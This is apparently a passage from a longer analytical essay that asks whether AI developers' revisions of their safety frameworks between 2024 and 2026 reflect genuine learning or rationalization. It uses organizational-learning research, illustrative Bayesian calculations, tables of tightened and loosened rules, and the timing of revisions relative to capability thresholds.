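People have more room to believe what they like when a standard is vague. Kunda describes research in which people tended to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, but did so less when the researchers gave them a specific definition. Staff deciding whether their company's security is "appropriate" have similar freedom, and may sincerely conclude that it is.

A reason that someone invents after acting can still contain useful information. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that rationalization exists partly to provide such information. Instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to act sensibly without knowing why, and by making up a reason they may arrive at a true belief. In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Most women obey because it is the custom. If a woman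 concludes that she avoids the seafood because it is dangerous, she is mistaken about her motive, but she now believes something true about the seafood.

Staff at an AI company might similarly stop running a test because it is tedious, and later say they stopped because they judged it uninformative. Their explanation would be false, but the test might really have been uninformative.

Cushman's argument works only if whatever shaped the behavior was a good guide to the matter in question. Fijian custom has had generations to adapt to poisonous fish. Deadlines and revenue shape much of what a company does, and they give it frequent feedback about shipping products but almost none about rare catastrophes. The psychology is also disputed. Stafford's reply to Cushman, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, challenges the evidence that people rationalize as much as psychologists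 suppose.

### How organizations draw false lessons

Argyris and Schon's *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* distinguishes single-loop learning, in which an organization corrects errors within its existing standards, from double-loop learning, in which it changes the standards themselves. It compares single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room is cold but can't assess whether the temperature setting is right. After a late round of tests, a developer would be doing single-loop learning if it started the next round earlier, and double-loop learning if it asked what the deadline was for and changed its priorities as a result.

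Argyris and Schon say that the new standards produced by double-loop learning aren't necessarily better than the old ones. They also don't count every change of standards as learning. They describe a chemical company that wants to grow and sets up a research division. The division invents technologies that would take the company into consumer products, a business its managers don't know, which conflicts with the predictability they also value. If the chief executive's faction overrules the others, Argyris and Schon would not call the result learning, because neither side understands the conflict any better. They would call it learning if the managers examined why they want growth and which kinds of predictability matter, and then reset their priorities.

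Safety frameworks involve the same kind of conflict between keeping up with competitors and stopping when the risk is too high. A developer might publish the same revised policy after an honest inquiry or a power struggle. The developer may also have mixed motives. For example, safety staff might support a longer testing interval to get better tests, while product staff might support it to get fewer interruptions.

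Even a sincere organization can draw the wrong lessons from its own history. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations learn by turning inferences from experience into routines, such as rules. Because the routines don't preserve the history behind a lesson, later staff can follow a rule without being able to check its reasoning. The paper uses the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about what caused what.

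This is a particular danger in good times, when all but exceptionally bad routines appear to work. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards. A safe record up to then was therefore very weak evidence that its framework worked, and equally weak evidence that the company could do without the rules it was dropping.

Developers cannot easily make up for weak evidence by gaining more experience, because catastrophes are rare and AI models change quickly. Levitt and March add that organizations make the problem worse by changing things too often, because each change alters the situation before anyone has understood it. They also advise against making several changes at once. Anthropic changed its testing interval, safety buffer and thresholds together in October 2024. After rewriting its framework in February 2026, it issued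 four more versions by July. Each change may have been sensible, but it would be hard to tell afterward which ones had helped.

People also interpret the same events to suit themselves. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a failed policy tend to say that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough. Anthropic partly blamed the political climate for the failure of its old policy, while its critics blamed Anthropic, but we would expect them to disagree this way whoever was right.

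Even agreement within a company would be weak evidence of learning. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) argues that organizations with few events to learn from must balance agreeing on what happened against getting it right. Levitt and March nevertheless conclude that organizations do learn, and that learning should be compared with other ways of making decisions, such as bargaining, which also go wrong.

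### Six tests for a retrospective

This research suggests six questions to ask about a company's account of what it learned:

1. Did the company record the lesson before it wanted the change?
2. Does it cite specific events?
3. Does it admit facts that are costly to admit?
4. Does the remedy fit the fault?
5. Do its lessons ever make the rules stricter?
6. Can outsiders check the account?

If staff wrote down a problem while the company still meant to keep the rule, they weren't inventing an excuse for dropping it. But outsiders rarely know when a company began to want a change, and the date it announced one is a poor substitute. Anthropic, for instance, was already working on its revision when it published its first reflections. A genuine lesson may also lack an earlier record, because staff had only just learned it or because companies seldom publish half-formed doubts.

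**Specific events** let readers work through a company's reasoning for themselves. Google DeepMind referred in 2025 to lessons from earlier versions of its framework but named none, so readers could not do this. But a company can select true events that favor its conclusion. In another study that Kunda describes, people who had been led to value introversion tended to remember their introverted moments first. A single dramatic event can also mislead an honest company. After a break-in, for example, it may guard against another one and neglect a more likely accident.

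**Unflattering admissions.** A company that only wants to look good has little reason to volunteer its failures. Clapham and Schwenk (1991) note in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* that researchers have repeatedly found that managers take credit for good results in their annual reports, though the researchers disagree about whether this is a deliberate attempt to impress people.

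But a company can also gain by admitting fault. In 18 years of chief executives' explanations to shareholders, Salancik and Meindl found that managers of unstable firms claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more than managers of stable firms did. They concluded that these managers lacked real control and were trying to appear to have it. Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* reports that companies that took responsibility for poor results had higher share prices a year later. Better-run companies may be more willing to take the blame, so this doesn't show that the admissions raised the price. Still, an admission is more convincing if it could lead to a lawsuit, a lost customer or a delayed product than if it mainly makes the company look conscientious. Anthropic's admission that it had finished some tests three days late probably did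 it little harm.

One way to judge whether a remedy fits a fault is to describe the fault to someone who doesn't know the company and ask what they would do about it. If a forecast is unreliable, they might suggest dropping the safety margin that depends on it, or they might suggest widening the margin. A company that considers only the convenient answer invites suspicion. But most faults have several reasonable remedies, and a critic can nearly always think of a stricter one. A remedy may also address problems that the company didn't mention. Even a perfect fit is little evidence of motive, since the factory manager's remedy also fit perfectly.

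Experience should sometimes show that a rule was too lax, so a company that is learning should tighten some rules as well as loosen others. Suppose a company's original mistakes were equally likely to make its rules too strict or too lax, and it has honestly corrected six of them. The chance that all six corrections loosened the rules is 1 in 64, or about 2 percent. But developers may have deliberately started with cautious rules. If 80 percent of the mistakes were on the strict side, the chance rises to 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. Counting changes also treats them as equally important, so a company could tighten five minor rules and abandon its most important one. And a company may tighten its rules because a new law requires it, which isn't evidence of learning.

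An explanation is more useful when outsiders can check whether it is true. Emory University (2004) describes an experiment in which people judged a company that had blamed an earthquake for its bad results. They judged the company's prospects less harshly when they learned that the earthquake had struck near its stores. In another version, the earthquake was far away, and the researchers warned that such self-serving explanations can backfire.

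When a company arranges for a check may matter as much as whether it does. In experiments that Kunda reviews, telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced some biases if they were told before they saw the evidence, but had no effect if they were told afterward, even though they had not yet made their judgments. If companies behave similarly, reviewers appointed before testing starts should do more good than reviewers who read the finished account. But even early reviewers can give false comfort if the company chooses what they see. Companies sometimes have good reasons for giving accounts that are hard to check, since publishing full details of a weapons test or a security weakness could help an attacker.

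### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a sign of this kind should count. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company changed its rules because of what it learned and that it is rationalizing. The reader also thinks that a learning company would loosen a particular rule with probability 0.6, and a rationalizing company with probability 0.8. If the company loosens the rule, the probability that it is learning becomes

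(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

The reader has become only slightly more suspicious, because learning companies often loosen rules too. Now suppose that the company also tightens another rule at considerable cost to itself. The reader thinks a learning company would do this with probability 0.5 and a rationalizing one with probability 0.1. The probability of learning rises to

(0.43 × 0.5) ÷ (0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

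The tightening changes the reader's estimate much more than the loosening did because a learning company is five times as likely as a rationalizing one to do it. If a rationalizing company were equally likely to tighten, perhaps because doing so required almost no sacrifice, the estimate would have stayed at 43 percent.

Readers who accept these numbers can still reach different conclusions if they started with different views. Someone who was 80 percent confident that the company was learning would end up at about 94 percent, while someone who started at 20 percent would end up at about 48 percent. The result also concerns only the company's motive. A lesson can be false, as the safety officer's was, so a reader who is 79 percent sure that the company acted on what it learned still has to ask whether the lesson was true.

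### Why the signs are seldom independent

The calculation assumes that a rationalizing company is no more likely to tighten one rule when it loosens another. But a company about to announce an unpopular loosening has a reason to announce something stricter alongside it. If that raises a rationalizing company's chance of a burdensome tightening from 10 to 30 percent, the final probability of learning is about 56 percent instead of 79 percent.

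Several of the six signs can also have the same cause. A company with an honest culture will tend to keep dated records, describe specific failures and invite outside review. But a communications team that knows what critics look for could supply dates, details and a few modest admissions in a single document. A reader who treats each sign as separate evidence will become much too confident that the company has learned.

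Agreement among companies raises the same problem. Suppose three developers report the same lesson, and each report is twice as likely if the lesson is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, three independent reports would make the lesson about 89 percent likely to be true. If two of the companies copied the first, it would be only 67 percent likely. Levitt and March warn that part of what an organization learns from others may be its own earlier knowledge coming back to it. The developers read each other's frameworks, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. Critics can also repeat one another, so three articles about the same missing document are not evidence of three broken promises.

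The best corroboration comes from outsiders with their own records, such as Hugging Face after the July 2026 break-in.

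## Whether the stated lessons support the changes made

Anthropic's October 2024 revision is the easiest to check against its stated lessons, because the company listed four shortfalls and described what it did about each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind seldom tied a change to an event, so for most of their revisions readers can only compare the change with the reason given.

### The testing interval

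Three months is about 91 days, so the round of tests that ended three days late overran by roughly 3 percent. Anthropic responded by doubling the interval. If the overrun had been the whole problem, it could have made a much smaller change:

- count the three months from the start of one round to the start of the next, so that a slow round doesn't break the rule
- allow a grace period of, say, two weeks
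- let the Responsible Scaling Officer extend a deadline in writing, with a reason, and tell the board

The developer could also have kept the rule unchanged. The officer already had to report deficiencies to the board every quarter and could have included a harmless delay in that report.

Anthropic also changed how it counts the interval and now allows about a month to finish a round. That allowance would have covered a three-day overrun even if the interval had stayed at three months, so lengthening the interval by another three months needs a separate justification.

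In July 2026 Anthropic solved a similar problem with a narrower change. It has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and staff had been forced to add very recent developments at short notice. Version 3.4 of its policy kept that schedule but let each report describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

The case for a six-month interval is that the overrun was only a symptom. According to Anthropic, frequent rounds had crowded out more comprehensive testing and work on better methods. The length of the overrun is a poor measure of that problem, since a developer that finishes only slightly late may have skipped much of that work.

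Suppose a careful round of testing takes a team six weeks. On a three-month schedule, the team spends 46 percent of its time running tests and has 7 weeks left in each round to build better ones. On a six-month schedule, it spends 23 percent of its time running tests and has 20 weeks left. Adding a two-week grace period to the three-month schedule would have lowered the share only to 40 percent. If this is roughly what was happening, doubling the interval was a reasonable remedy regardless of the size of the overrun.

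Anthropic published too little to show that its evaluations were rushed. It reported that the three extra days had produced "higher-quality evaluations," which can support either side. If three days made a difference, the schedule must have been tight, but two more weeks might then have solved most of the problem. Anthropic also didn't say that staff skipped the missing elicitation techniques for lack of time, which would have been good evidence of rushing.

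Anthropic could also have kept the three-month check but made it lighter. Its first policy allowed testing in stages, starting with something simple such as multiple-choice questions and moving to slower tests only if a model did well. A light round every three months and a full one every six would have freed much of the same time. This would have worked only while models still failed the quick tests, and in biology they later began passing them.

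The longer interval was a drawback because, in October 2024, scheduled checks were still Anthropic's only way to track gains from fine-tuning and new tools. If advances in reasoning were speeding up those gains, as OpenAI later reported of its own models, Anthropic halved the frequency of its checks just as they were becoming more useful. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order an early assessment but did not have to.

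The testers probably did need some relief, then, but Anthropic has not shown that they needed three more months.

### The safety buffer

Anthropic said it could not confidently predict how far its warning thresholds were from real danger. A company can respond to this uncertainty by acknowledging it, testing more often, or setting the thresholds to trigger earlier.

On its updates page, Anthropic said only that it had "updated the new policy to note this situation." This admission is honest, but it does not reduce the risk.

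More frequent tests protect against a buffer that turns out to be smaller than intended. Suppose a model just misses the alarm at effective compute C, and the real buffer is threefold instead of sixfold. The model becomes dangerous at 3C, but under the fourfold rule the next test isn't due until 4C. If Anthropic tested at every doubling, the alarm would go off at 2C, and the model would still have

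3C ÷ 2C = 1.5

left to go, which is the margin that Anthropic originally wanted.

Now suppose that the true buffer could be anything from twofold to eighteenfold, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale so that sixfold is in the middle. The chance that it is smaller than fourfold is

ln(4 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(18 ÷ 2) ≈ 32%

In those cases, a model that fell just short of triggering the alarm could become dangerous before its next test. Testing at every doubling would prevent this. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher safety levels might call for tests at every doubling or a more conservative buffer.

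This remedy conflicts with the lesson about rushed testing. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train frontier models was growing 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold. Together these multiply effective compute by nearly twelve each year, so it quadruples in about seven months and doubles in a little over three. Testing at every doubling would have returned the teams to roughly the schedule under which they had been rushed.

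Staff can make an alarm go off earlier without extra testing. If they can't tell whether it goes off threefold or sixfold below the dangerous level, they can lower the score that triggers it until even a pessimistic estimate leaves enough room. The company then gets more false alarms and pays for some safeguards before it needs them.

Anthropic moved partly in this direction, so its response was better than its updates page suggests. Under the October policy, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It expected "a substantial period" in which it might apply stronger safeguards to models that it could not show were close to the threshold. If a model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 measures were ready.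 In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its new model needed them.

For autonomy, however, Anthropic loosened the requirement. A model that reached the old level would now prompt more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that those abilities did not warrant ASL-3. It may have been right about the threat, but its difficulty in predicting buffers was not a reason to act later.

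### Elicitation and the autonomy tests

Anthropic promised to track cases where staff leave out a basic step, although the obvious remedy is a checklist. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the new minimum standard for fine-tuning, but that standard would not have caught the omission of either technique that staff missed.

Anthropic's general explanation for removing specifics was that particular methods go out of date. This supports adding to a fixed list of methods rather than removing it, because an outdated minimum wastes only a little effort and doesn't stop anyone from doing more. Chain-of-thought prompting in particular requires little more than an extra instruction and a longer answer.

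Best-of-N sampling is harder to require everywhere. Ten attempts at a long programming task cost about ten times as much as one, and an expert might have to read ten answers to an open-ended biology question to find the best. Anthropic could have required both techniques unless testers explained in their report why they had left one out. Tracking comes close to such a requirement if someone outside the testing team reads the explanations.

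In the same update, Anthropic removed its only numerical standard for elicitation, which was 1 percent of a model's training cost. It replaced this with the effort expected of a realistic attacker. The new standard makes more sense in principle, since an attacker's budget doesn't rise with the developer's. But it is harder to check, and Anthropic introduced it just after finding that its testers had done too little elicitation.

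The 2023 policy also had a rule for under-elicitation. If Anthropic discovered that a deployed model could pass tests it had earlier failed, it would stop deploying the model to new customers, write a detailed post-mortem and change the policy to prevent a recurrence. Nobody had shown this of any model in 2024, so the rule did not apply. Anthropic nevertheless replaced it with a broader rule on interim safeguards that does not require a post-mortem.

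After changing its autonomy tests without announcing it, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy. A narrower remedy would have been to keep a published test and let the Responsible Scaling Officer replace it, as long as the change was announced publicly. Anthropic partly did this in a footnote, which said it expected to post updates at least every 6 to 12 months describing, "where possible," the results that would show a model was no longer safe under ASL-2.

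### The March 2025 additions

Anthropic's next revision, version 2.1, took effect on 31 March 2025 and mostly added requirements. It set a new threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic defined substantial help as bringing a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards.

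Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research in two. The October policy required at least ASL-3 security both for automating an entry-level researcher's job and for dramatically speeding up AI progress, and Anthropic expected to require more. Version 2.1 relaxed the requirement for automating the job to ASL-3, with no mention of anything higher, and raised the requirement for dramatic acceleration to at least ASL-4. It also required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals before the company would consider an automated researcher safe. In October, Anthropic had only expected to require one.

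These additions count against the view that Anthropic only loosened its policy. In October the company had promised more detail on the safeguards for AI research once its models could do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It supplied much of that detail early, while still describing that capability as in the future.

But a new threshold does little until a company says what it will do when a model reaches it. Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards and planned to add them later. The next version, in May, did not include them, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole system. Version 2.1 also dropped the commitment to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance. Anthropic explained in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." It promised instead to describe the safeguards for a threshold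 before training or deploying a model that reached it, which is still a deadline, but a later one than it set in 2023.

Anthropic described the additions as a clarification and did not connect them to any experience. At the front of the new version, it repeated its October sentence about accounting for "the lessons we've learned over the last year."

### The revisions by direction

The table lists the main changes at the three developers. "Clearer" means that a change mainly settled or simplified what the rules said.

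| Developer and date | Change | Direction | Lesson or reason cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Doubled the calendar interval between test rounds | Looser | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough ones |
| | Made the sixfold buffer an aspiration | Looser | Staff could not predict buffers confidently |
| | Replaced preset tests with a written case | Both | The best tests changed too often |
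| | Turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint | Looser | The old level did not warrant ASL-3 |
| | Allowed weaker safeguards if a rival is careless | Looser | What rivals might do |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | Added a threshold for state weapons programs | Tighter | None |
| | Split the AI research threshold | Clearer | None |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser | Analysis of the threat |
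| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Dropped the general commitment to pause | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| | Required regular public Risk Reports | Tighter | Two years' experience, in general terms |
| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Required a safety case at every misuse threshold | Tighter | The procedure also suited the gravest risks |
| | Dropped fixed testing intervals | Looser | None |
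| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Extended safety cases to some internal use | Tighter | Models could do harm before release |
| | Deleted its statement about putting work on hold | Looser | None |
| Google DeepMind, Apr 2026 | Raised recommended security for three kinds of misuse | Tighter | None |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Removed the low and medium risk levels | Clearer | They played no operational part |
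| | Began testing safeguards directly | Tighter | The old method was "flawed" |
| | Dropped tests at every doubling of compute | Looser | None |
| | Removed persuasion | Looser | It did not fit the new criteria |
| | Allowed weaker safeguards if a rival is careless | Looser | What rivals might do |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 (practice, not framework text) | Extended monitoring of training and tests | Tighter | The Hugging Face break-in |

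Eleven of these 21 changes loosened the rules, seven tightened them, one did both, and two mainly made them clearer. None of the three developers only loosened its rules. If each of the 18 changes that only loosened or only tightened the rules had been equally likely to do either, at least 11 would have loosened them about 24 percent of the time, so the imbalance is unremarkable.

The count also depends on which rows the table includes. In October 2024, Anthropic removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), and in July 2026 it promised to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report. A longer table would include both changes.

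The kinds of rules that changed are more informative than the count. All three developers relaxed their testing schedules, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave up general statements about stopping work. Much of the tightening consisted of written arguments and reports, which the company usually judges for itself. The developers therefore tended to give up rules that outsiders could check against a calendar or a published number, and to take on duties that are harder to check. Exceptions include Google DeepMind's later promise to assess each new frontier model when it first deploys it externally.

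Only Anthropic reported finding that a strict testing schedule didn't work. Its lesson would have good support if three companies had each found this.

Two of OpenAI's changes best fit the faults it described: it began testing its safeguards directly, and it extended its monitoring after the break-in.

OpenAI's reason for removing the low and medium levels is less complete. Those levels didn't restrict what OpenAI could do, but they gave the public information about its models. For example, METR noted in March 2025 that OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. Under the newer framework, OpenAI would report only that such models were below High.

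### Weight and wording

The table has one row for Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause and one for OpenAI's removal of two levels that had imposed no requirements.

People can also disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework. Anthropic presented its October 2024 threshold for AI research as an addition. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman called this change a weakening because he thought the new threshold was much higher than the autonomy threshold it replaced. He also considered the new deployment standard weaker, but not the new security standard. He saw little weakening in the weapons threshold.

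A clarification can loosen a rule too. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI research included compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve overall. In Anthropic's own example, a normal year brings a threefold gain from more computation and a threefold gain from better algorithms, or ninefold in total. Two years' progress is then

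9 × 9 = 81-fold

If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. If doubling productivity brought two normal years of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve only ninefold and the total gain would be 27-fold. Anthropic had therefore settled on the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to reach. Stein-Perlman had made a similar calculation for the 2024 threshold and found that progress from sources other than computation would have to speed up 2.7-fold.

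In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again, so that a model would not cross it if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else kept overall progress from speeding up. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would still cross it. Anthropic wanted the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the new wording may fit that aim better, but it gives less protection to anyone who had relied on the broader reading.

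Clearer wording can also tighten a rule. In 2023 Anthropic defined the non-state attackers it would guard against as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies. Its fuller list in October 2024 included its own employees, except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Readers could therefore see what Anthropic was giving up in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders.

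## Whether revisions came just before a limit would bind

Readers have more reason to suspect a company's decision to loosen a rule if complying would have delayed a product that week than if the rule was not restricting the company, even if the company explains both decisions in the same words. Loosening a rule that is not restricting it gains the company little, but avoiding a delay gains it a good deal and gives it a motive to find fault with the rule.

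AI companies release models so often that many revisions come shortly before a release. If a company releases a significant model every two months, a revision on a random day has about an 11 percent chance (7 ÷ 61) of falling in the week before one. The timing matters only if the company loosened a rule that would have constrained the model it was about to release.

| Revision | Next relevant event | Gap |
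|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, 22 May 2025 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's version 2, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 day |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, 22 May 2025 | 8 days |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model reaches one of the old policy's costlier thresholds | Unknown |

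Anthropic's October 2024 revision looks the least suspicious, because by the company's account its models were still well short of the thresholds. The testing schedule was already a burden, though, since it took up staff time every three months and Anthropic had just overrun it. Its models may also have been fairly close to the autonomy threshold, which the company loosened in October, judging by its teams' forecasts for Claude 3 Opus that spring.

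OpenAI's one-day gap is the shortest, but it is weak evidence that a limit was about to bind. OpenAI must have done most of its testing of o3 under the old framework, and nothing it said about the update suggests that the old limits would have blocked the release. Its dropped promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse is more suspicious, because keeping it would have meant extra work on o3. However, OpenAI did not rewrite the framework before Astra reached the Critical level in 2026.

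### Eight days in May 2025

Anthropic was already building its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply them to its next frontier model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still far enough below the weapons threshold not to need them, but its improvement on some biology tests suggested that later models soon might not be. On 14 May 2025, the company amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard did not cover threats from "sophisticated" insiders. It announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

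Anthropic called the amendment minor, but the new footnote gives "sophisticated" an unusual meaning based on access rather than skill. Employees count as sophisticated insiders if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Before the amendment, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." One critic thought the new exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. They also pointed out that outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand its own staff may not withstand organized criminals, whom Anthropic still promised to keep out.

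Anthropic's policy effectively required the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4, although the company called its use a precaution. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy required stronger safeguards whenever Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. The company could not make that determination for Opus 4.

If Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard, the policy would have required temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't possible, the company would have had to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Any of these steps would have been a problem for Anthropic, which was about to launch its best model.

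There is some evidence that Anthropic would have fallen short. Some staff had read the standard as requiring protection even against employees with authorized access to the weights, which Holden Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time available. The wording before 14 May supports the staff's reading. Anthropic also said in its 22 May announcement that it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

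None of this proves a breach. The critic suggested that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary controls that were too expensive to keep. It might also have decided only after 14 May that it couldn't rule out that the threshold had been reached. But the critic thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its evaluations until after it lowered the standard.

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards 611 days after its first policy took effect, so a revision on a random day in that period had a 1.3 percent chance (8 ÷ 611) of falling in the last eight days. But a late revision would also be likely if the motive were innocent, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and outside auditors had suggested important improvements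 to its early designs. Engineers doing that work would have had to settle which employees the standard covered, a question that had mattered much less while ASL-3 was a distant plan.

If this is what happened, we would expect staff to have found some places where the standard was too weak and others where it was too strict. Version 2.2 made only one substantive change, which made compliance easier. This slightly favors the suspicious reading, but one change is a very small sample. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by saying, when it amended the footnote, whether it already met the old wording.

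### What the old policy would have required in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that could take over an entry-level researcher's whole job. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped its general commitment to pause. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic made the change to avoid a limit it was about to reach.

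But crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to do little that it hadn't already done. Under version 2.2, the company would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had announced the previous May, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The policy did not require an automatic pause. Anthropic had already prepared its *Sabotage Risk Report* to meet the AI R&D-4 standard, and the report concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible." The company could probably have declared the threshold crossed and continued much as before, as long as it could show that the model was well short of the next thresholds.

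The threshold for helping state weapons programs, called CBRN-4, would have caused much more trouble. Anthropic's statement of 10 February mentioned only AI research, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same warning about CBRN-4, in words repeated from the report on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had still not defined the ASL-4 safeguards it expected CBRN-4 to require, although it had to do so before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. The policy's section on temporary measures covered only ASL-3.

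Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it had declared that a model crossed the CBRN-4 weapons threshold or the AI R&D-5 threshold (the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically). The company could have invoked its exception for cases where rivals were careless, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own. The case for suspicion is therefore stronger for the weapons threshold than for the AI research threshold.

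Anthropic's judgment on AI research shows how uncertain such decisions had become. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher. The company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Five of the 16 did not initially answer that the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

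METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected that the lowest answer available was "unlikely," defined as any chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

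METR also thought the survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," might have nudged staff toward answers that ruled out ASL-4. The title is also odd because the policy attached ASL-3 security, not ASL-4, to this threshold. Some employees may have believed a "yes" would have heavier consequences than the policy imposed. If so, they could have felt the pressure Karnofsky described even though this threshold was easy to satisfy.

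### Changing the policy early or late

Karnofsky responds to the suspicion mainly by saying that he began pressing for the change in February 2025. That was a year before version 3.0 and three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, so the difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 can't have prompted the effort.

This is good evidence of his own motives but weaker evidence of the company's. One employee's starting date doesn't explain when the board agreed. In March 2025, a month after he started, Anthropic added CBRN-4 to its policy and made AI R&D-5 a separate threshold. He later blamed these two thresholds for distorting the company's judgment, so he evidently had not yet persuaded his colleagues. They may have changed their minds over the following year because of his arguments, or because the thresholds were getting closer.

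Karnofsky does not deny that the limits were approaching, and he thought the last possible moment to change the policy could come "relatively soon." He argued that waiting until then would send a much worse signal by showing other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He wished the change had come much faster. He also considered writing the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic had to invoke its exception, but he expected that working under two incompatible plans would confuse staff.

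*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay critical of the rewrite, agrees that openly withdrawing a commitment early shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and is especially preferable to silently changing the policy right before a release. By this standard, version 3.0 compares well with version 2.2, the May 2025 amendment. Anthropic published that amendment and its reasons, but did so right before a release.

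If a company always drops a limit a year before it would take effect, the timing will never look suspicious, but the limit will never stop anything. Revising a limit early is therefore some evidence of candor, but it doesn't show that the commitment was worth much while it lasted.

### Records that would settle the question

Anthropic's last internal security assessment under the old wording would be the most useful document for judging the May 2025 amendment. If Anthropic already had adequate protection against employees who could request access to the weights, the amendment gained it little, and the innocent explanation is probably right. If the assessment listed that protection as missing, Anthropic lowered a standard it was about to fail. The date when Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 would help show whether it had already broken the rule. The number of employees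 who could request access would show how much protection it gave up.

Several of these facts should be recorded, because the policy required Anthropic to write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying the model.

For version 3.0, Karnofsky's proposals from early 2025 would show whether he gave the same reasons then as he did a year later. The board papers would show whether Anthropic expected a particular model to reach CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, and when. Test results for Claude Mythos Preview would be especially informative. By late April 2026, METR was noting that its review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to Mythos. The timing would look much worse if Anthropic had early results before 24 February suggesting that it could no longer rule out CBRN-4 for Mythos, and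 better if the board had settled on the rewrite before anyone tested the model.

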